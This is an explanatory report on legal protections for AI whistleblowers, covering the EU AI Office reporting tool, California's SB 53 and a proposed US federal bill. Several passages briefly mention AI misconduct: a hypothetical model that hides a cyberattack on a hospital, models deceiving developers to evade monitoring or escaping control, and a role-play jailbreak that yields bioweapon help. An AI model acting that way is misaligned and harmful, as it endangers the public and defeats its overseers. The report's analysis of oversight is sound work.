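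A published policy lets outsiders find design faults, such as a missing deadline or a recipient with a conflict of interest. Employees can also cite it when the company ignores its own procedure. However, the policy's text does not show whether anyone uses the channel or what happens to them afterwards. In 2026 the Institute gave all nine companies 0 for measuring how well their systems work. As good practice, it suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years.

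Anthropic has come closest to giving evidence of how its reporting channel works in practice. Its policy commits it to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of compliance, which AIWI calls a first among frontier developers. AIWI also says that Anthropic informally told METR about the use of its channel during a review of its safety framework, but it gives no figures. Outsiders therefore do not know how many reports Anthropic's staff have sent, and AIWI wants the company to publish this data regularly.

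Regular figures on the number of reports and their success rate would be informative only alongside a survey of how many employees saw a problem and stayed silent. For example, two companies with identical policies might each have 100 employees who notice a different danger in the course of a year. At the first company, 40 people report and managers fix 20 of the problems, while at the second, only five people report and managers fix four. The second company could advertise a success rate of 80%, against 50% at the first, although it left 96 dangers in place instead of 80.

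Companies reasonably worry that disclosing small numbers of reports could identify the people who made them. For example, colleagues might work out who sent the only report about biological risk in a given spring. A company could instead publish totals over several years, or let an outside evaluator inspect the cases in confidence and report whether the company had followed its policy. The outside evaluation would also test the quality of the company's decisions, which totals cannot do.

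Some companies in other industries publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. The Institute names Volkswagen, Siemens and Microsoft as companies that publish them every year. Microsoft publishes totals, in which a complaint like Jones's would be one report among many.

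## The European Union's reporting tool for breaches of the AI Act

Staff who distrust their company's internal channel can go to a public authority instead. On 24 November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against model providers and some other companies, opened an online channel for their reports. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals.

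The European Commission says the tool is meant for early detection. According to its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, insiders can help the AI Office detect violations that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust" and might otherwise go unnoticed. This works only if the AI Act already covers the danger when the insider sees it, and some of the Act's duties do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

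### Who can report, and about whom

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes Commission guidance that lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of management or supervisory bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers.

Reports can concern any provider of a general-purpose model, or a company whose AI system the AI Office supervises directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The same applies to AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated for special supervision, such as Facebook and LinkedIn. National authorities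 supervise most other systems, including those for critical infrastructure, the police and the courts.

Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Through a secure inbox, they can follow the progress of their report and answer the AI Office's questions without giving a name. The inbox is useful because an anonymous report is hard to investigate if nobody can ask its author what a document means.

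According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report and fourteen to state whether the case falls within its powers. It then has three months to report on its follow-up, or six in exceptional circumstances.

According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral reviewer. It acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

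The European Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports to national authorities, if they hold such figures centrally, but this requirement does not cover reports to the AI Office.

### Which duties already apply

A report is most useful when it concerns a duty that the authority can enforce. The AI Act's duties take effect in stages, and the July amendment postponed those for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or in regulated products.

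| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 for models released since then; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
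| High-risk uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The December 2026 bans are directly relevant to the scandal over Grok. They cover systems intended to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. An xAI employee who knew that Grok lacked those precautions could now report a breach to the AI Office, since Grok runs on xAI's own model.

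### What the AI Office can do with a report

The duties of model providers applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million.

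For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve documents. If the company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

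These requests rely on companies to describe their own conduct. A whistleblower's documents would let the AI Office check the answers. A company that gives a false answer risks a further fine. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which could delay formal action on an urgent report.

Staffing may cause further delay. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). One report of a dangerous model could occupy several of them for weeks, because they would have to test the model as well as read the documents.

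### Legal protection since August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the article, which is a single sentence.

The Whistleblower Directive's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, so for its first eight months the tool accepted reports that the Directive did not automatically protect. The Commission warned users that during that period they had no legal protection if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach. Users had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a field that the Directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data. AIWI argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law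 and that the Directive therefore applied from the start, but an employee who relied on that argument would have risked losing in court.

To be protected under the European Union's Directive, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. The authority does not have to find a breach, so somebody who misreads a test result in good faith is still protected. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

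People may go straight to an authority, but member states must encourage them to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. Someone who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office qualifies for protection on the same terms as for a report to a national authority.

The Directive protects public disclosure when an authority fails to act or the danger is imminent. It also protects a person who goes straight to the public because reporting to the authority carries a risk of retaliation or has little chance of success, for example because the company might destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with it. It is less clear whether the Directive protects someone who goes public after reporting to the AI Office and hearing nothing for three months, because the relevant rule refers to deadlines for companies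 and national authorities. A court would probably apply the same rule to the AI Office, but a cautious employee would want legal advice before calling a journalist.

Banned forms of retaliation include dismissal, bad references, industry blacklists, damage to a person's reputation on social media and cancelled business contracts. The ban also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and people who helped the whistleblower in confidence.

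An employee who goes to court must prove only that they reported a breach and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The test Ganz and Koch propose for the United States is harder for employees, who would first have to link the penalty to their report. If the Directive had covered Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI, the company would have had to justify it from the outset.

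Contracts cannot remove these rights, even by requiring private arbitration. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully stop a former employee from reporting a breach of the AI Act. The Directive also protects people who reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe that doing so is necessary to expose the breach. Someone who reports a failed safety test may need to send the results but would probably not need to send the model's weights. The Directive does not excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a manager's account to get evidence.

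### An evaluator finds a hidden incident

Suppose a developer released one of the most advanced models in March 2026 and hired an outside evaluator to test it. One of the evaluator's employees finds in the developer's logs that the model carried out a cyberattack that shut down a hospital's computers. Managers had recorded the event as a routine fault and had not reported it to any authority.

The report should go to the AI Office, which alone enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models. The developer has broken a duty that already applies to it, because providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must track and report serious incidents. If it had released the model in 2024, it would generally have until August 2027 to comply, and the evaluator might have no breach to report yet.

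The Directive covers breaches at any organisation that a person deals with through work, as well as attempts to conceal them. The evaluator's employee is therefore protected even though another organisation broke the rule. If the developer cancelled the testing contract in revenge, that would also count as retaliation, because the protection extends to the whistleblower's employer.

If only the evaluator had seen the logs, the AI Office could not ask the developer about that hospital without revealing who had reported the attack. It could instead ask for the records of every incident in the past year. The evaluator's report would come too late to help the hospital, but it could lead the AI Office to require better safeguards before the model attacked anyone else.

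### An engineer finds bias in hiring software

Suppose an engineer works for a small firm whose software ranks job applicants using a model licensed from another company. The engineer finds that the software recommends applicants from one ethnic group less often than equally qualified applicants from others.

This report would go to a national authority, since the firm did not develop the underlying model. If LinkedIn had built the same tool into its platform, or OpenAI had built it on one of its own models, the AI Office would be responsible. An engineer who chose the wrong authority would lose time, but the report might still reach the right one, because the AI Office refers reports outside its remit to national channels.

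The larger difficulty is that the AI Act will not require providers of recruitment software, which it classes as high-risk, to check for bias and correct it until 2 December 2027. Since July 2026 companies have been allowed, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias, but until the high-risk duties begin, the Act does not require the firm to check for it.

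Even then, software already on the market is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly. The same bias could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as the firm sold the product unchanged. If the software were new or redesigned, the engineer could report a breach of the AI Act with the Directive's protection. A national equality body could also obtain any documents it needed from the authority that supervises the software.

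An employer who uses the software may already be breaking other laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring. But the Directive does not cover anti-discrimination law, so a report about discrimination alone would be protected only if national law went further. The Directive does cover the protection of personal data, so the engineer would be in a stronger position if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the software also processed applicants' data unlawfully. The data protection authority would then be the natural recipient of the report.

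### Complaints from people outside the company

The Commission runs two other channels for people who are affected by AI or build products with it.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Model providers, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
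| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Model providers | No |

A rejected applicant who suspects that an AI system on LinkedIn broke the AI Act could use the Complaint Tool, but would have to give a name, contact details and a detailed description of the alleged breach. The description would be difficult to write for someone who cannot see how the system treated other people.

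According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, people cannot use that form to complain about model providers' own duties, such as reporting incidents. The downstream channel covers those duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but only companies that build on the model can use it. A journalist who suspected that a developer had hidden an incident could not use any of the three channels, so the AI Office depends on insiders and business customers for such reports.

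Business customers have reasons to hesitate before using the downstream channel. PPC Land, a trade news site, points out that a company using it complains in its own name about a supplier it depends on. The supplier can gain access to the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it.

### Dangers that break no rule

The AI Office welcomes information about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, according to AIWI. The Directive's protection covers only conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the relevant EU rules. An employee could therefore use the tool as the AI Office intends and still have no protection against dismissal.

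The AI Act narrows this gap for the most advanced models by legally requiring their developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the company in LawAI's biological-weapon example sold its model in the EU, a tester could probably report the release as a breach of the duty to reduce risk.

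Whistleblowers are in a weaker position before a model's release, when a warning could do the most good. The Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. In their guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch write that it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This is a serious gap, because a model used only inside the company can still escape its test environment or help an employee steal data.

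Two features of the Directive reduce the problem. It covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so an employee who knows that the company will release a model next week without the required safeguards can report this before the release. It also protects people who reasonably believe that their report falls within its scope, and an employee could argue that the uncertainty over internal use made that belief reasonable. Whether that argument would succeed is uncertain until a court has ruled on it.

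### Staff outside the Union

Most of the leading developers are American, and so are many of the people who know most about their models. These people can use the tool, and the AI Office can act on their reports if the company offers the model in the EU. But EU law does not protect a researcher employed in San Francisco under a Californian contract from dismissal.

Protection depends on the employment relationship, not citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive covers people who work in the EU under a non-EU contract and people who work elsewhere under an EU contract. AIWI describes the protection more narrowly, as applying to people whose contracts are under EU law. An American working in a European office under a US contract should therefore take legal advice before relying on the protection.

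For staff in the United States, anonymity is the main safeguard, though a weak one for small teams working on unreleased models. AIWI suggests that some US staff may also qualify for the SEC's protection, through a separate procedure, if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. They still have reasons to report to the AI Office, which has technical expertise and can fine their employer. AIWI points out that 20% of the SEC's awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States, so reporting to a foreign regulator is not unusual.

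### Uneven national laws

The Directive tells member states what their laws must achieve, but an employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on national law in a national court. States had to pass these laws by December 2021. Koivula and Koch report that all had done so by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission review had found several of the laws deficient, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Not all national authorities accept anonymous reports. States have also set different conditions for public disclosure, so an email to a journalist that is lawful in one country could be grounds for dismissal in another.

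When Koivula and Koch wrote, member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and they expected some to be late. They thought people would probably be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could pass the case to the AI Office. That advice predates the tool, and following it can delay a case. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system that the AI Office supervises, the AI Office has up to four months to decide whether to act.

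Some countries were also slow to appoint authorities to enforce the AI Act, one reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk rules. According to the guide, Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated anyone to receive protected disclosures about AI. Staff who report on a model provider can avoid this problem by going directly to the AI Office, but the engineer with the biased hiring software would have to depend on the national authority.

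## California's protections and the proposed federal law in the United States

Most staff of the leading American developers work in California, so whether they can report a danger without losing their jobs depends largely on state law. According to LawAI, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, although several cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing.

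### Reports of broken laws

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. Employees can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the breach. They can also call the state attorney general's hotline. The attorney general's office passes each case to the right authority and must keep the caller's name confidential during the initial review, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

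Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. It also excludes independent contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming and safety evaluations, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Courts sometimes find a dismissal unlawful because it violates a clearly established public policy, but whistleblowers often cannot predict whether a court will do so in their case.

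Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes some risky conduct illegal, so any employee can report that conduct under section 1102.5. It also protects a smaller group of employees who report catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken.

### Safety promises that are now legally binding

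SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have more duties. In January 2026, using public information, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as large. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since.

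Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance with it. All developers covered by the law must report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

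These duties close part of the gap for dangers that are otherwise legal. A large developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety framework now breaks California law, and any employee can report the breach, whatever their role. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A release that would have breached the old version may then be lawful.

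Employees can also report an incident that their company has hidden from the state, but most events count as incidents only after somebody has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer outside a test to evade monitoring, which counts before anyone is harmed if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic risks that break no law

Protection for reporting a danger that is not illegal covers only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also mean only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, and a court may have to decide between these readings.

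The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
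- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. LawAI objected that an earlier draft did not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent help with conventional explosives, and the final text does not cover this either. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The law also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so a company could argue that its model only repeats what a textbook contains.

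The single-incident requirement excludes harm that many users suffer separately. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot contributes to one suicide a year for every ten million users. With a billion users, that is 100 deaths a year, twice the threshold, but each death is a separate incident.

Most harms to rights also fall outside the definition. Microsoft's violent images, Meta's rules on romantic chats with children and Grok's alleged racial bias would not have qualified as catastrophic risks. Devin Kim's warning that Grok could give usable guidance on biological weapons might have qualified, but xAI dismissed him before SB 53 took effect.

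Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported in December 2025 that the law protects staff only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. It based this on the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. But that list determines whose job makes them a covered employee, and does not limit what they may report.

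Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the same outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but her worry is fair because the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A cautious employee may not want to be the first to have a court decide whether a risk qualifies.

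### Who receives the reports

California's law protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, so an employee who warned that office about a danger that broke no law might have no protection. The law also does not protect reports to journalists, outside evaluators or the public.

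Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. The law goes further than OpenAI's own policy, which leaves its Compliance team to decide which reports reach the board.

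A quarterly briefing may still come too late. If an employee reports a problem the day after a briefing, the directors may not hear of it for three months, and SB 53 does not require the company to postpone a release in the meantime.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected by the ban on retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

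The attorney general may have trouble acting on a report. The institute finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no law forbids the danger. The office also needs staff who can tell whether a model helps with biological weapons. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, but it does not give the number of respondents. It also reports that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert.

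From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Until then, there are no official figures on how many people have used the new protection. The summary does not have to count reports from other employees, so it may miss many warnings about broken safety frameworks.

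### Remedies for retaliation

In a lawsuit under SB 53, the burden of proof works as Ganz and Koch recommend. Once the employee has linked the penalty to their report, the company must justify the penalty.

The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from reporting, and must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal.

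Legal commentators disagree about whether California's law lets whistleblowers claim damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note for employers, says covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and expects lawsuits over what relief is available. The law's section on retaliation mentions only lawyers' fees and court orders, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, which probably explains the disagreement.

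California's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, earns $10,000 in less than eleven minutes, so any real deterrent must come from lawsuits and bad publicity.

### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53, which LawAI had praised for its breadth, protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. San Francisco Public Press traces the narrower final wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The change went against the advice of the governor's appointed expert group, which favoured protecting contractors and other third parties.

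The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted at the time that outside red-teamers and auditors would be unprotected. The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the final scope "concerning". Ordinary employees also lost protection. An engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while fixing something else may know as much about it as the safety team but may not be a covered employee.

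The senator behind SB 53, Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office did not name the people involved. He defended the law as a "very bold new step" because it covers safety practices that may not break any law. Such coverage is new for AI companies, but federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect workers who report hazards that are legal.

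Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended limiting protection to safety staff. He said that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly, and that developers wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public". The limit may also bring better-informed reports. But protected reports go only to officials and people inside the company, so protecting more staff would not expose secrets to the press or to rivals. The publicity that developers fear is more likely to come from a lawsuit over retaliation, as in Kim's case, which a company can largely avoid by not retaliating.

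The draft that LawAI reviewed required a risk to more than 100 people, but the final text broadened the bill by lowering that threshold to more than 50. Staff outside the safety teams can still report breaches of SB 53 under section 1102.5. The narrowing elsewhere in the bill therefore matters most for dangers that neither break a law nor breach a published framework.

Staff in some other states have wider protection than those in California. New York's frontier AI law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on the state's general whistleblower statute. That statute covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, even to a single person, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Illinois's general statute protects any employee who reports such a danger in good faith. A tester in a developer's New York office may therefore have more protection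 than a counterpart in San Francisco.

### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460. Grassley's main reason was that AI companies' secrecy agreements discourage staff from speaking to the federal government, including Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill.

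The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about two subjects:

- An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. The term also covers any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.

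An unlocked server holding a leading model's weights would be a security vulnerability, but a prompt that makes the model explain how to build a weapon would not, because it does not help anyone acquire the model. A report about the prompt would be protected only if it disclosed an AI violation.

The federal bill would set no minimum number of deaths and would apply far beyond the largest developers. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that it is not limited to AI companies. For example, a nurse could report a hospital that ignored a dangerous diagnostic system. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would not cover breaches of state law, so someone who reported only a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections.

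Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days, the complainant could sue in federal court and have a jury trial, unless they had caused the delay in bad faith.

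A successful complainant would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration first. This would help former staff bound by terms like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements, but it would protect only reports to the listed recipients, not public criticism.

### The changes proposed in July 2026

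Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose amendments. They mainly object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could use any cosmetic measure as a defence. They propose protecting reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

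This overstates the burden somewhat, because the bill also protects employees who reasonably believe a violation has occurred, even if they could be wrong about the company's response. The phrase also has a sensible purpose, since a company that has promptly fixed a danger has arguably done nothing wrong. But an employee who has just discovered a danger cannot point to a failure to respond, because the company has not yet had a chance to. Read literally, the bill might not protect the employee who first tells a manager, although that report is the most likely to prevent harm.

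The other proposals would extend protection to anyone with access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would include outside evaluators, who often test models without being paid by the developer. Gitau and colleagues also propose covering breaches of state AI laws, protecting people who refuse unlawful orders, and presuming retaliation when a penalty comes within 90 days of a report.

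They want the bill to mention equity explicitly because a court might exclude it from back pay. The pay figures they cite for Anthropic's engineers imply a median cash salary of about $240,000 to $312,000 a year, out of total pay of about $557,000. Double back pay on the cash alone would be between $480,000 and $624,000 for one year. Unless the court awarded the equity as damages, doubling would do little more than replace the missing equity and would barely penalise the company.

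Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe $100 million, or 10,000 times California's maximum penalty. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or five years in the most serious cases. Such penalties would get executives' attention, but they might also make managers afraid to dismiss a poor performer who had once filed a report.

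The most contentious proposal would protect public disclosure when earlier reports had failed, when reporting was futile or likely to lead to retaliation, or when danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, two of the paper's four authors, do not go that far in their guide for legislators.

### A contractor finds a dangerous but legal weakness

Suppose a self-employed red-teamer in California tests an unreleased model for a large developer. She finds that a simple role-play prompt makes the model give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer has broken no law, and its published framework does not forbid releasing a model with this weakness. She wants to tell the attorney general.

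The danger probably meets SB 53's threshold, but the contractor is probably not a covered employee. Greenberg Traurig warns developers that California's broad definitions of "employee" and of joint employers may affect their contractors. A court might therefore treat her as an employee if she had long worked full-time for the company, but she could not be sure of this before reporting. SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent reporting also protects only covered employees, so her non-disclosure agreement might still bind her.

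Her best option might be to tell an employee on the safety team, who could report the danger to the attorney general with protection. The employee would have to be willing to take on the risk, and this would not protect her own contract.

The federal bill would cover her as an independent contractor. If she told the developer and it ended her contract the next day, its lawyers could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. If it released the model with a filter she had easily defeated, she could reasonably believe that it had responded inadequately and could go to a regulator or a member of Congress, but by then the public would have access to the model.

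| Question | California law | Federal bill as introduced | Federal bill with the proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it cover the contractor? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Could she safely report before the company responds? | Probably not | Uncertain | Yes |
| Could she safely report after an inadequate response? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Could she safely go to the press? | No | No | Only if an exception applied |

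If the weakness concerned conventional explosives, SB 53 would not protect even a safety team member who reported it as a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would treat the two weapons alike.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting what staff can reveal. A developer may spend years on a training method that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. LawAI accepts that developers would invest less in research if rivals could quickly acquire the results.

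SB 53 and the federal bill largely avoid the trade-secret objection by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. The objection would be much stronger if they also protected disclosures to the press. California also exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Officials must consider the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report with other parts of government, and the attorney general's yearly report cannot reveal trade secrets.

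A whistleblower who reports a danger that breaks no law could still be liable for revealing trade secrets, because the immunity for reporting in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies only to suspected violations of law. The federal bill would protect only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company might argue that it does not protect a report that unlawfully reveals a trade secret. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of the dangers that the bill covers.

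Security is a harder problem, because a report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could leak from the government. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised a similar concern about the risk summaries that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state. The federal bill does not create the secure government channel that LawAI recommends, and would let a whistleblower send a report on defeating safeguards to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. A whistleblower can reduce the danger by describing the weakness without giving the prompt that exposes it.

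The trade groups also called SB 53 an unnecessary special rule for one industry. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that existing law already covered AI safety and drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They said the new standard would be subjective because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

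Researchers do disagree about risk, but the groups overstated how much existing law covered. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, but Gitau and colleagues say its whistleblower section protects reports of shareholder fraud. They also cited a California rule on unsafe working conditions, which may not help someone worried about danger to the public. The standard is also not entirely new, since courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in federal employees' cases for three decades.

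The direct cost of whistleblower protection is probably small for a company that can afford to train these models. SB 53 requires a notice to staff, an anonymous reporting channel and regular updates, and OpenAI already had a channel before the law passed. Investigating mistaken reports is a larger burden because it takes staff time and causes delays. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, including its whistleblower protections, and said the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

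### The bill's progress in Congress

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the federal bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a full debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Broad support does not guarantee success under this procedure. Earlier that month Senator Rand Paul blocked a different proposal, which would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements.

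A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change California's protections first. It would set federal rules for the most capable models and replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that her co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. Obernolte also co-sponsors the federal whistleblower bill.

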